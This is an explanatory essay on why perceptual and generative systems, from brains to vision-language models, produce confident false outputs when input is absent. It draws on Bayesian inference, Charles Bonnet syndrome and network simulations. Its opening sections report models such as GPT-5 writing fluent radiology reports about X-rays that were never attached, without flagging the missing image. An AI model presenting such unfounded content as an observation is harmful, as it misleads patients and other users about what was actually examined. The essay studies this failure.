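# Why generative and perceptual models give confident false outputs when their input does not constrain them

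## What the input contributes to a percept or an answer

When a brain perceives something or a program generates text or images, it combines a present input with what it has already learned. The input may be light on the retina, a sound recording, a photograph or a typed question. The learned part is called the prior, which is how probable the system rates each possibility before it receives the input. In a machine, the prior is often part of a generative model, which has learned how its data are distributed and can produce new examples with or without an input. An output can therefore be fluent and detailed even when the input contributes nothing to it.

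Suppose a patient asks a vision-language model (a language model that also receives images) to read a chest X-ray, but the upload has failed and nobody has noticed. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe this hypothetical case in *Mirage* and tested its essentials by asking GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching a file. GPT-5 returned a report in the format radiologists use, describing a heart of normal size and clear lungs and concluding that there was no acute abnormality. This is a reasonable guess about an unknown patient, but it reads as an observation of an actual X-ray.

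### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with evidence. In words: take how probable each hypothesis was beforehand, multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and an input x:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) · P(h) / P(x)

P(h) is the prior, P(x | h) is the likelihood, and P(h | x) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis h given the input x. Dividing by P(x) scales the posteriors so that they sum to 1. Suppose one patient in ten at a clinic has pneumonia, and a certain shadow appears on 80 per cent of X-rays with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without. A shadow then raises the probability of pneumonia from 10 per cent to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47 per cent. An X-ray that comes out black leaves the probability at 10 per cent, because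 this is equally likely to happen with sick and healthy patients.

Perception always requires a prior. Nour and Nour (2017), in *Perceptual distortions and deceptions*, recall a problem that George Berkeley recognised in the eighteenth century: the flat image on the retina has infinitely many possible three-dimensional sources. A familiar example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube that seems to flip between two orientations, both of which fit the same lines. Nour and Nour conclude that normal and abnormal perception differ in degree, depending on how much the observer's expectations influence the percept.

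That influence has an exact size when the prior and the measurement error both follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Let a reasoner expect an object to be 10 centimetres wide, with variance 1. Precision is the inverse of variance, and it sets the weight that each source receives:

posterior precision = prior precision + measurement precision

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + measurement precision × measured value) / posterior precision

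| What arrives | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement of 20, variance 1 | 15 | 0.5 |
| A measurement of 20, variance 99 | 10.1 | 0.99 |
| No measurement | 10 | 1 |

A measurement as reliable as the prior moves the estimate halfway to the measured value and halves the variance. The poor measurement, with a precision of 1/99, gets one hundredth of the total weight, so the estimate hardly moves. With no measurement, the reasoner has only the prior, including its uncertainty, and should report "about 10, probably between 8 and 12, and I have not measured it". Some theories of perception hold that the brain similarly weighs its signals by their reliability.

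### Why a strong prior does not explain false confidence

A system with strong expectations will report them confidently when the input fails, but its report need not be false. If long and accurate experience has narrowed the prior variance to 0.01, the reasoner may say without looking that the width is between 9.8 and 10.2, and it will be right about 95 times in 100. Strong expectations also cannot explain why a model sometimes gives a specific answer when its prior is weak. Three letters and four digits allow roughly 176 million number plates, so a reasoner asked to read the plate in a missing photograph should give any one of them almost no probability, yet a model may still print one. Nour and Nour concede a related difficulty with human hallucinations, since those that patients recount are often bizarre and seem entirely unexpected in their surroundings.

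Several further faults could explain the confidence. The prior may be narrower than the world warrants, or the system may count its own expectation as evidence. If the system feeds its expected value of 10 back into the formula as though it were a measurement with variance 1, the mean stays at 10 but the variance falls from 1 to 0.5, so the system becomes more confident without any new input. Nour and Nour mention a similar proposal that, in states resembling acute psychosis, the brain mistakes its predictions for new sensory data.

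A third possibility is that the system settles on one value and drops the rest of the distribution. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, base their theory of missing images on this idea. In their account, the model in effect fills in the picture most typical of the question and answers about that picture. Averaging over every picture that might have accompanied the question would leave the answer as uncertain as it should be. Settling on a single picture discards that uncertainty, unless one picture dominates the distribution. They assume in their mathematics that the model settles on one picture, and did not observe this inside a model.

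### Absent, uninformative and ignored inputs

With no input, Bayes' rule has no likelihood to multiply the prior by, so the prior is unchanged. An uninformative input, such as visual noise, a blank page or silence, has the same effect because it is equally probable under every hypothesis being considered. In both cases, the correct answer is the prior, together with a statement that the evidence is missing. When the input is informative but the system ignores it, the prior is the wrong answer because the evidence would have changed it.

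What an ignored input lacks is input constraint, the degree to which the output would change if the input changed. Ahmed and colleagues give this a formula for vision-language models, under the name of grounding:

G = average of KL( p(answer | question, image) ‖ p(answer | question, other image) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The average runs over questions and over pairs of images that could go with the same question. If G is zero, the model gives the same distribution of answers to a given question whatever the image.

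G describes a model's behaviour across many images. It is harder to tell whether an image contributed to a single answer, since the image may happen to match what the model would have produced without it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, accept that nobody can tell from the output alone, so they use a proxy. They put each question to the model with and without its image, and suspect that the image played no part when the two responses give the same answer in closely similar words. When the model answers both times but differently, they class the response as ambiguous, because the image may have informed the answer given with it, or its mere presence may have led the model to make up a different answer.

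A wrong image is hard to place in this scheme. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) pairs each test question with its proper image, an unrelated image of the same kind, an unrelated image of another kind, and a black rectangle. Another patient's X-ray contains plenty of information, but not about the patient in question. A model that describes what the wrong X-ray shows has at least used its input, whereas a model that describes the expected one has ignored it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore score the two responses differently. People also find the distinction difficult to make. Their two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blanks.

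### Unfounded and false

Asadi and colleagues stress that an answer about a missing image can be correct in every respect. If the GPT-5 report had been about a real, healthy patient, every line of it would have been true, though still unfounded. People can also draw false conclusions from real evidence, as when a radiologist mistakes a smudge on the film for a lesion.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model used its input. If nine in ten of the X-rays in a test are normal, a program that always answers "normal" scores 90 per cent without using the images. On 46 per cent of the questions that Ahmed and colleagues collected, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. That count includes lucky guesses, which are more likely with five models than with one, but it still shows that models can answer real test questions correctly without the input.

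### How a network turns an input into words

Most of these models are neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers called vectors. An encoder converts an input into vectors, and a decoder turns vectors into an output such as a sentence or a picture. In the standard vision-language model, as Ben-Levi and colleagues describe it, an encoder processes patches of the image and a learned projection converts the result into vectors like those the language model uses for text. In the models they examined, these vectors, called image tokens, come before the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. If there is no image, the sequence is shorter and has no empty slot where the image would have been.

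Inside the language model, each position in the sequence has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted average of their contents to that position's vector. In this design, an image can affect an answer only through these heads. If they take little from the image tokens, the answer depends mostly on the text.

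At the end of the sequence the network computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 yield probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. So do logits of −8, −9 and −10, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A classifier with the labels cat, dog and horse must therefore divide the full 100 per cent among the three animals, even for a picture of static, unless its designers add a label for none of them. A language model, by contrast, can abstain, which means declining to answer or pointing out that information is missing. For example, it can produce the sentence "no image is attached". But probability is also divided between that sentence and all the model's other possible outputs, so the model may produce something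 else.

Generation proceeds token by token. The program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so that for an input x

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model's early choices constrain its later ones. If a model has to name the tissue on a microscope slide it does not have, it might pick "kidney" with a probability of 25 per cent. Terms from kidney anatomy then become very probable, and the rest of the description is consistent and sounds expert, although all of it depends on a guess.

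### Two senses of confidence

The kidney example also shows why "confident" is ambiguous. It may refer to the probability that a model assigns to its output. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the answers given 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. "Confident" may also refer to wording without hedges such as "perhaps", "I think" or "I cannot see the image". A model may flatly assert an answer to which it assigns a probability of 25 per cent, or add routine disclaimers to one to which it assigns 99 per cent.

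Asadi and colleagues measured confidence by wording. They had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt, and they counted it as confident if it did neither. Their results therefore don't show what probabilities the models assigned. Those probabilities would also need careful interpretation, because softmax gives the probability of a token, not of a claim. "Kidney" and "renal" compete for probability even though they support the same diagnosis, and the words after a guess can have high probabilities merely because they are consistent with it.

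### Hallucination, confabulation, mirage

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a percept without a matching stimulus. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the word's meaning has changed in computing. Researchers in machine translation used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation it covered anything the source document did not support, whether or not it was true. With general-purpose language models it came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong. These usages conflict. If a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination by the summarisation standard but correct by the standard of factual question answering.

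Others, including the computer scientist Mary Shaw, object to the word "hallucination" because it makes software sound like a person and plain errors sound like quirks. Some prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' term for a patient's sincere but invented account of something not remembered, arguing that a language model fills gaps and perceives nothing. But confabulation is also a clinical term, so it too tends to make software sound like a person.

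Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" more narrowly, for cases where a model describes an input that nobody supplied and gives no sign that it is missing. They distinguish this from hallucination, by which they mean adding ungrounded detail within a valid setting, such as an extra object in a real photograph. Liu and colleagues would presumably reject this distinction, because they count an output as a hallucination whenever it implies a claim that is false of the relevant world. Their examples include a web-browsing program that sets out to click a button the page does not contain, and describing an X-ray that does not exist seems to be the same kind of error. They exclude cases where a model is internally uncertain but has learned to sound sure. This exclusion is hard to apply, because their formal test examines only the claims in the output, which looks the same whether or not the model is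 uncertain.

The narrow sense of "mirage" is still worth keeping because it refers to a situation that an experimenter can create by removing the image. "Hallucination" can then mean output content that neither the input nor the facts support.

Whatever the name, an explanation has to cover where the false content comes from, why nothing suppresses it, and why the system reports it with confidence, in one sense or the other. Bayes' rule partly explains where the content comes from, because a prior can supply it when the input does not. The second question is about inhibition, meaning any process in a brain or a network that suppresses a state or an answer. Neurologists were already asking this question about the brain in the 1880s.

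## Brains and networks cut off from their input, from the 1880s

The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson argued in his Croonian Lectures of 1884 that a brain injury can add symptoms as well as remove abilities. He pictured the nervous system as a hierarchy in which higher centres restrain lower ones. When disease destroys a higher centre, the patient loses its function, and the lower centres, which are still healthy, become active without restraint. Jackson attributed hallucinations and delusions to this released activity, so on his account healthy tissue produces the false content.

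In the 1960s the American psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West extended the idea to perception in his theory of perceptual release. West supposed that the brain keeps traces of past perceptions, and that steady sensory input normally keeps them out of awareness. If the input fails while the brain is still sufficiently aroused, the traces emerge. He compared this to a man looking out of a window at his garden, with a fire burning in the room behind him. In daylight the man sees only the garden. As the garden darkens, the glass begins to reflect the room, and he may mistake the furniture for something outside. In West's theory, sensory input both informs the brain of what is there and inhibits percepts that do not match it.

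### Charles Bonnet syndrome

If West was right, people who lose their sight but are otherwise healthy should sometimes hallucinate, and some do. In 1760 the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his grandfather, whose sight was failing but whose mind was sound. The condition is now called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) summarise the clinical reports in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*. About half of people with impaired vision have simple hallucinations such as flashes, dots and shapeless blobs. Complex hallucinations, of objects, people, animals or whole scenes, affect about 11 to 15 per cent. They are vivid and often strange, with figures in elaborate costume, fantastic creatures and extreme colours. Episodes can last from seconds to hours and may recur for days or years. Drowsiness makes them more likely.

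Patients generally realise that what they see is unreal, at least on reflection or after somebody corrects them. It is hard to say what percentage do, because the usual definition includes this insight, and a doctor might give another diagnosis to a patient who firmly believed in the visions. Physicians also disagree about whether the name should cover damage to the visual cortex or only disease of the eye. The syndrome shows that people can have visions as vivid as real sight without believing them. In Reichert and colleagues' explanation, only the visual areas lack input, so the rest of the brain can reason normally about what those areas produce.

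Evidence from brain imaging and injuries also indicates that the content of hallucinations comes from the brain systems used in ordinary perception. *From Tones in Tinnitus to Sensed Social Interaction in Schizophrenia* (ffytche and Wible, 2014) reviews findings that the areas active during a hallucination correspond to what the person perceives. Injuries to early visual areas, which process small patches of the scene, can cause complex hallucinations, but these seem to be prevented when the injury includes the visual association cortex, which deals with whole objects.

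One experiment counts against the release theory. A patient had begun hallucinating after damage to early visual areas. Doctors treated the patient with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnet held against the head to alter activity in the cortex beneath, at settings thought to suppress what remained of those areas. Reichert and colleagues point out that if signals from early areas restrain the higher ones, weakening those signals further should have made the hallucinations worse. Instead, the hallucinations stopped for a time. This result from a single patient suggests that early areas can help sustain a hallucination.

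The timing of hallucinations is also hard to explain with the theory. When people suddenly lose their sight, hallucinations begin only after hours or days, but simply removing a restraint should have an immediate effect.

### False memories in a Hopfield network

Release theory does not explain how a released trace becomes a complete and stable percept. The physicist John Hopfield supplied a possible mechanism in 1982 with a network that stores patterns and recovers them from fragments. Each unit is either on (+) or off (−). The weight between two units is the number of stored patterns in which their states agree, minus the number in which they differ. To recall a pattern, the network updates its units one at a time. Each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the weight between them, adds the products, and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative. The network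 stops when no unit's state would change.

Here is a network of eight units that has stored three patterns:

| Pattern | States of the eight units |
|---|---|
| Stored A | + + + + − − − − |
| Stored B | + + − − + + − − |
| Stored C | + − + − + − + − |
| Never stored | + + + − + − − − |

The last pattern is a majority vote of the other three. It differs from each of them in two of its eight places, but the network can still stop there. For example, its second unit is on, and the other seven units contribute 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 3 and 1, which add up to 1, so the unit stays on. The other seven units also keep their values. Physicists call such a pattern a spurious state.

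Hopfield described recall as movement downhill on a landscape of energy, defined for states s and weights w as

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over every pair of units

No update can raise the energy, so the network ends in a valley. The spurious pattern's valley is shallower than those of the stored patterns, with an energy of −12 rather than −20, but the network still cannot leave it. The network also has no blank state. It settles into a definite pattern from any starting point, including random noise, and nothing in the final pattern shows whether it was stored.

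Removing connections makes this worse. If the eight-unit network loses its weak connections, those with weights of 1 or −1, only four connections remain. Each has a weight of −3 and holds two units in opposite states. The stored patterns are still stable, but so are ten patterns that are neither stored patterns nor their mirror images, up from eight. The weak connections had given the stored patterns lower energy than the mixtures, and without them all the stable states have the same energy, −12.

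Psychiatrists took an interest in such effects because the brain also removes connections. The density of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, peaks in childhood and then falls to about 60 per cent of its maximum. In the frontal cortex, much of this pruning happens in adolescence, shortly before the age at which schizophrenia most often begins. Hoffman and Dobscha (1989), in *Cortical Pruning and the Development of Schizophrenia*, used a computer model to explore whether pruning and schizophrenia are connected. *A Visual Metaphor Describing Neural Dynamics in Schizophrenia* describes an early simulation using a network of 10 by 10 units that had learned a number of symbols. After heavy pruning of its weak connections, parts of the network tended to re-create a pattern that matched no stored memory. The modellers supposed that a person would experience such self-generated activity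 as a hallucination or as an outside force controlling their thoughts, but they could not test this with a network that stored only abstract symbols.

### Words during silence

Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan, psychiatrists at Yale, then simulated the voices that many people with schizophrenia hear. Their 1997 network translated a stream of simplified speech sounds into words. It had 148 units: 25 for the incoming sound, 40 in a hidden layer, 40 that stored the hidden layer's previous activity, and 43 for the output. The stored activity served as a working memory, so earlier words in a sentence could influence how the network identified the next one, as happens when a listener fills in a word lost in noise.

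The network's vocabulary had 30 words. Each had its own input pattern, which turned on about a quarter of the sound units, and its own output pattern, which coded its meaning and grammar. "Cop", for instance, turned on output units for noun, animate and human, and one for the word itself. An algorithm chose the word that best fitted the output, or recorded no word if nothing fitted clearly. Hoffman and McGlashan trained the network on 256 grammatical sentences, repeated 60 times with part of the sound information missing. They then tested it on 23 new sentences, again with degraded sound, separated by pauses in which all the input units were off for five steps. They counted any word detected during a pause as a hallucination.

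They pruned the connections between the working memory and the hidden layer, starting with the weakest. Removing up to about 65 per cent of these connections improved the network's recognition of degraded words. Performance declined after that, and beyond 77 per cent the network began to produce words during the pauses. McGlashan and Hoffman (2000), in *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Developmentally Reduced Synaptic Connectivity*, convert these thresholds to shares of synapses, assuming that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. The figures are lower because weak connections then contain few synapses. Detection improved up to a loss of about 30 per cent and deteriorated above 35 per cent, and hallucinations began above 40 per cent.

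The network tended to hallucinate "won't" after a noun that could grammatically precede it, so the content of the hallucinations came from what it had learned about word order. Silence alone did not cause them, since the network had not hallucinated during the same pauses before pruning. Pruning removed inhibitory connections as well as excitatory ones, which may have let an expectation left over from the last sentence reach the output without being suppressed. Disabling whole units, by any of three methods, did not produce hallucinations. Changing the excitability of the memory units could abolish the hallucinations without changing the poor word recognition, which McGlashan and Hoffman compare to the effect of antipsychotic drugs.

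The simulation led to the prediction that, if hallucinated voices come from an over-pruned speech system, patients who hear them should also miss more spoken words. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* recounts that Hoffman and McGlashan compared hallucinating patients, other patients with related diagnoses and healthy volunteers, and found that the hallucinating patients did miss more words, especially when the sound was degraded. In 2006 they compared several versions of the network with people who repeated unclear speech while listening to it. According to the review *Hallucinations*, the version that best matched the hallucinating patients combined excessive pruning with a compensating reduction in the effect of dopamine, a chemical that adjusts the responses of nerve cells.

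This is better support than most models of hallucination have, but it is indirect, because the experiments measured how people recognise speech and could not count their synapses. Post-mortem studies do find fewer connections in the brains of people who had schizophrenia, but they cannot show that the loss caused the voices. Feinberg, who had earlier proposed that a fault in adolescent pruning causes schizophrenia, objected in the letter *Mechanisms of Hallucinations* that subtle faults in the circuits between the thalamus and the cortex would have wider effects than losses within the cortex, where connections are more redundant. He also pointed to corollary discharge, the internal signal by which the brain marks an action as its own. If that signal fails, a person might mislabel their own thoughts as somebody else's speech. Hoffman and McGlashan acknowledged in *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan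 Reply* that their simulation had only 148 units and a limited ability to hallucinate. It produced single words following speech, whereas patients usually hear whole phrases, often when nobody is speaking.

### From Hopfield networks to Boltzmann machines

A Hopfield network stores patterns but does not learn what they have in common, so it can offer only a crude model of seeing. The Boltzmann machine, a product of the 1980s, differs from it in two ways. Its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their input, and some of them are hidden, meaning that they stand for features of the data and not for the data themselves. A hidden unit might come to signal a corner or the stroke of a digit. For a unit i that is either on (1) or off (0), the probability of firing is

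P(xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ)))

The sum is the input from other units, and b is the unit's bias, which sets how readily it fires. If the machine runs for long enough, it visits each overall state x with a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)), so it visits low-energy states more often than high-energy ones. Unlike a Hopfield network, it can move to a higher-energy state and so escape a local minimum. Training shapes this distribution to resemble the data, turning the machine into a generative model.

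Training alternates between two phases. In one, the program fixes the visible units to a real example, and in the other it lets the network generate freely. The change in each weight is then proportional to

average of xᵢxⱼ with data − average of xᵢxⱼ when running freely

Training strengthens the connection between two units that fire together more often on real data than in free running, and weakens it if they fire together more often in free running. The weakening suppresses patterns that the machine produces but that don't occur in the data. Learning stops when the units fire together equally often, on average, in both phases. In practice, programmers cut the free-running phase short because waiting for the network to reach its long-run behaviour takes too much time.

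In *Hallucinations in Charles Bonnet Syndrome Induced by Homeostasis* (2010), Reichert, Series and Storkey built what they describe as the first computational model of the syndrome. They used a deep Boltzmann machine, which stacks several hidden layers above a visible one. Signals travel in both directions, so a middle layer combines evidence from below with expectations from above. In their model, the visible layer held an image of 20 by 20 pixels, and each of the three hidden layers had 26 by 26 units. Each unit in the first hidden layer received input from a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and each unit in the top layer received input from the whole layer below. The researchers trained the model one layer at a time on 60,000 images of single squares and triangles at various positions. In 2013 they added a second version trained on handwritten digits.

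### How a blinded network begins to see

The mechanism they tested was homeostasis. Nerve cells tend to keep their average firing rate near a set level, and experiments have shown that cells deprived of input become more excitable over hours or days. In the model, Reichert and colleagues recorded each unit's average activity during normal perception and took it as the unit's target p. After removing the input, they measured the new average a and repeatedly changed the bias:

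Δb = η (p − a)

The rate η was 0.1 in the 2010 model. The weights, which hold everything the network has learned about shapes, did not change.

A unit that normally receives an input of 2 and has a bias of −2 fires with a probability of 0.5, because the two cancel. When the input disappears, only the bias remains and the probability falls to 0.12. The rule's first step raises the bias by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.12), or about 0.04. After roughly a hundred steps the probability is 0.45, and it returns to 0.5 as the bias approaches 0, even though the input is still missing. If the original input then came back, the unit would be too excitable and fire with a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.5.

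Restoring every unit's average activity could have filled the network with meaningless flicker rather than hallucinations, so Reichert and colleagues needed to check what the hidden units represented. They used a copy of the network to translate each hidden layer's activity back into an image, then compared the image with the training shapes, scoring a perfect match as 1. For the digits, the score was the probability that a classifier assigned to the image's most likely digit.

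They first showed that homeostasis can be useful. With intact images, the reconstructions scored 0.98 on average. Blacking out each pixel with a probability of 0.65 reduced this to 0.46, and homeostasis raised it back to about 0.9. But when the input was blank, the same rule caused hallucinations. At first the hidden layers represented the blank image correctly, even as the units became more excitable. Then well-formed shapes appeared abruptly and activity recovered faster, which suggests that the shapes were helping to restore it. The weights still linked units that had fired together in training, so making the units more excitable let them keep one another active in whole learned patterns.

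Reichert and colleagues ran further tests on one or both versions of the model and compared the results with clinical reports:

| Change to the network | Result in the simulation | Reports from patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blank input | A quiet period, then sudden onset | A delay of hours to days after abrupt loss of sight |
| Noise instead of a blank | Hallucinations after a smaller change in excitability | Some stop hallucinating once they lose all sight |
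| Only the top half blank | Shapes confined to the top half | Some see them only in the blind region, but reports conflict |
| First hidden layer silenced from the outset | Hallucinations develop | They can follow damage to early visual areas |
| First hidden layer silenced after onset | Hallucinations stop | They stopped temporarily in the patient given magnetic stimulation |
| Signals from above strengthened | Earlier onset | Drowsiness makes episodes more likely |
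| Learning continues on blank input | The ability to hallucinate disappears | Hallucinations can fade with time |

The worked unit shows why noise makes hallucinations easier to produce. If noise supplied a steady input of 1, the bias would need to rise only from −2 to −1. If nerve cells can adapt only to a limited degree, they may need some remaining input to reach the threshold, which would explain why complete blindness can end the hallucinations.

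The two silencing tests show how the magnetic stimulation result could arise without a release of inhibition. A network that adapts without its first hidden layer learns to function without it. If that layer is active during adaptation, the higher layers come to depend on its activity, which silencing then removes. Signals pass up and down between the layers, so each layer's representation of the shape sustains the other's. Circular inference, a later account of psychosis, relies on a similar double counting of expectations.

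To model drowsiness, Reichert and colleagues changed the balance between signals from below, which carry the input, and signals from above, which carry expectations. They took this balance to reflect the level of acetylcholine, a chemical linked in experiments to greater reliance on the senses. In the 2010 model, a setting of 0.5 meant normal processing. At 0.3, which favoured expectations, much smaller changes in excitability were enough to cause hallucinations. At 0.7, which favoured the input, the network never hallucinated. At intermediate stages of adaptation, the network would therefore hallucinate only when "drowsy".

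In another test, Reichert and colleagues left the input intact and showed the network one ordinary image throughout the period of adaptation. Units that represented other shapes were now too inactive and became more excitable, while those that represented the image became less excitable. Eventually the hidden layers represented objects that were not in the image, some of which shared no parts with it. The input no longer constrained the representation, although the image was clear and the weights were unchanged. Modestly strengthening the signals from below made the representation match the image again, which showed that the input pathway still worked and that the false representations came from a change in balance within the network.

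### What the Boltzmann model explains

The blinded network shows a distorted version of its prior. The content of its hallucinations came from what it had learned, but restoring activity affected which parts of that content appeared. Squares were the rarest hallucinations after the whole image went blank, although the original network had no such bias when it generated freely. When only a nine-pixel-wide strip on the right was blank, squares became by far the most common, because the triangles did not fit. In the 2013 version with the whole image blank, large shapes predominated, possibly because they activate more units and so restore activity more effectively.

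Reichert and colleagues suggest that the need to fit inside a blind region may explain why some patients hallucinate tiny people or objects. If a hallucinated figure has to be whole and fit inside a small blind region, it must be small, and it may look miniature against the real room around it.

The model replaces Jackson's loss of control with overcompensation, and no inhibitory centre fails. Each unit follows a rule that helps in normal conditions. The rule regulates how active the unit is, regardless of whether that activity is justified, so it cannot distinguish a failing eye from a dull scene.

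Confidence is harder to address, because the network makes no statements and has no part that evaluates its own images. Many of the digits it hallucinated were clear enough that the classifier, an unadapted copy of the network, assigned a high probability to one digit. This is confidence in the sense of probability, and it shows that a second system cannot always detect a hallucination by examining the image. Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome have other evidence, because they know their sight is poor and can ask whether anyone else sees the costumed figures.

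Researchers already knew most of the clinical facts in the table when they built the model, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting them would have been. The images were also far simpler than anything a patient sees. The model's predictions could be tested in people. For example, drugs that interfere with homeostasis after sight loss should delay or prevent hallucinations, and the visual cortex should be more active during a hallucination than it was during normal sight. Reichert and colleagues also make the counterintuitive suggestion that general stimulation of the deprived areas might help, provided it is too unspecific to form an image. In the worked unit, this stimulation would replace the missing input and make a change of bias unnecessary.

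Deistler, Yener and colleagues (2019) later applied the mechanism to touch in *Tactile Hallucinations on Artificial Skin Induced by Homeostasis*, using a deep Boltzmann machine and biologically inspired artificial skin. *The information theory of developmental pruning* reports that networks pruned inaccurately or excessively while their input continued became partially blind and lost units. Damage to connections therefore does not always produce hallucinations, and its effects seem to depend on which connections are lost and how the rest of the network adjusts.

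### The wake-sleep algorithm and a model of psychedelics

Boltzmann machines are slow to train because their free-running phase takes a long time. In 1995 Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published the wake-sleep algorithm, which avoids this problem by using separate connections for each direction. Recognition connections carry signals up from the image to increasingly abstract layers, and generative connections carry signals down.

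During the wake phase, a real image drives the network through its recognition connections. Each layer then tries to predict the activity of the layer below, and the algorithm adjusts the generative connections to reduce the error:

change in weight = learning rate × activity above × (activity below − predicted activity below)

If the unit above is at 1, the unit below is at 1 and the prediction was 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.07. In the sleep phase, the network starts from random activity in its top layer and generates an image downwards. Because the activity that produced the image is known, the algorithm can train the recognition connections to recover that activity. The network therefore learns partly from images it has generated itself. Only the phase determines whether the network is perceiving an image or generating one, and during normal operation the program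 keeps the two phases separate.

Bredenberg and colleagues, in *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics*, published in the journal eLife, simulate what happens when that separation weakens. They propose that drugs such as LSD and psilocybin move the waking brain part of the way towards dreaming. These drugs activate a serotonin receptor, 5-HT2A, found on the parts of cortical cells that receive signals from higher areas. In the model a single number, α, sets the balance. In the simplest form of the blend, a unit's activity is

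(1 − α) × signal from below + α × signal from above + noise

A value of 0 means the network is awake, 1 means it is asleep, and a simulated dose sets a value in between. Bredenberg and colleagues used a variant of this formula that favours positive signals, so that hallucinated strokes add to an image without dimming it.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, increasing α first added strokes to the digit shown. At high values, the result bore no relation to the original but kept the smooth lines and rough form of digits. Digit-like patterns also appeared when the network received a black image, which the researchers compare to the visions people report with their eyes closed. Training on small photographs produced only ripples, because the network was too weak to generate realistic scenes. Larger networks, trained by a more powerful but less biologically realistic method, produced textures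 and geometric shapes or increasingly bizarre faces, depending on the images they had learned from.

As controls, Bredenberg and colleagues raised α in an untrained network and added random noise to the units of a trained one. In both cases the images looked like static, so structured hallucinations in this model required both learned expectations and stronger top-down influence. Psychedelics also increase the variability of brain activity and the rate at which synapses change. The model reproduced both effects, but added noise did too, which means these two results do not distinguish the theory from a simpler one.

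The hallucinations are simulated, but some of the biology comes from experiments. Blocking 5-HT2A receptors largely removes the perceptual effects of psychedelics, and recordings from active mice show more variable responses in the auditory cortex after a dose. The model's most specific prediction comes from switching off the deepest layer of the digit network, which reduced variability in the image layer, with larger reductions at higher values of α. Added noise did not reproduce that pattern. Bredenberg and colleagues note that nobody had yet done the corresponding experiment in animals. The eLife editors call the evidence convincing that the model reproduces some features of hallucinations, but question whether the model applies to these drugs in particular.

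A rival theory, REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), proposes that the drugs reduce the precision of expectations, so that sensory signals have more influence. Bredenberg and colleagues acknowledge that imaging studies conflict, with some showing more influence from higher brain areas and others more from lower ones. They cite recordings from inside the brain in which the response to sensory input falls, and argue that only direct interference with the two kinds of input to a cell could settle the question.

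## Predictive coding and the weight of expectations, from 1999

REBUS takes its idea of precision from predictive coding, a theory of how the cortex combines expectations with signals from the senses. In 1999 Rajesh Rao, then at the Salk Institute, and Dana Ballard, of the University of Rochester, built an influential computer model based on the theory. They wanted to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but barely respond when the line extends beyond their own patch of the image.

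Rao and Ballard proposed that cells that respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one signal prediction errors. A higher visual area predicts the activity of a lower one, and these cells pass on only what the prediction missed. In natural scenes, a short piece of edge usually belongs to a longer one, so a higher area that receives the whole of a long line can predict its middle accurately, and little error remains. A short line on its own is unusual, so the prediction is poor and the error is large.

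### How the estimate settles

In the model, each level estimates what its part of the image contains. The higher level sends a prediction based on its estimate to the lower level, which subtracts the prediction from its own activity by inhibition and returns the remainder. The higher level then adjusts its estimate to shrink the remainder, and the cycle repeats. All levels do this at once, so an estimate in the middle of the hierarchy responds to two errors: the gap between the input and the estimate, and the gap between the estimate and the expectation from above. The model weights each error in proportion to its precision.

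For a single variable with estimate r, input x and expectation e, whose precisions are πₓ and πₑ, the rule is

change in r = k × [πₓ (x − r) + πₑ (e − r)]

where k is a small step size. Rao and Ballard's full equation handles many variables together and has a further term that pulls activity towards zero.

If the expectation is 4 with precision 1, the input is 8 with precision 3, and k is 0.1, the estimate moves from 4 to 5.2, 5.92 and about 6.35, and eventually settles at 7. There the upward pull of the input (3 × 1) equals the downward pull of the expectation (1 × 3). This is the precision-weighted average that Bayes' rule gives for bell curves.

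If the input's precision falls to zero, the first term disappears, whatever the value of x, and the estimate drifts from 7 to 6.7, then 6.43, and eventually back to 4, the expected value. In this model, only the error from the input can correct a mistaken expectation, and that error now has no weight.

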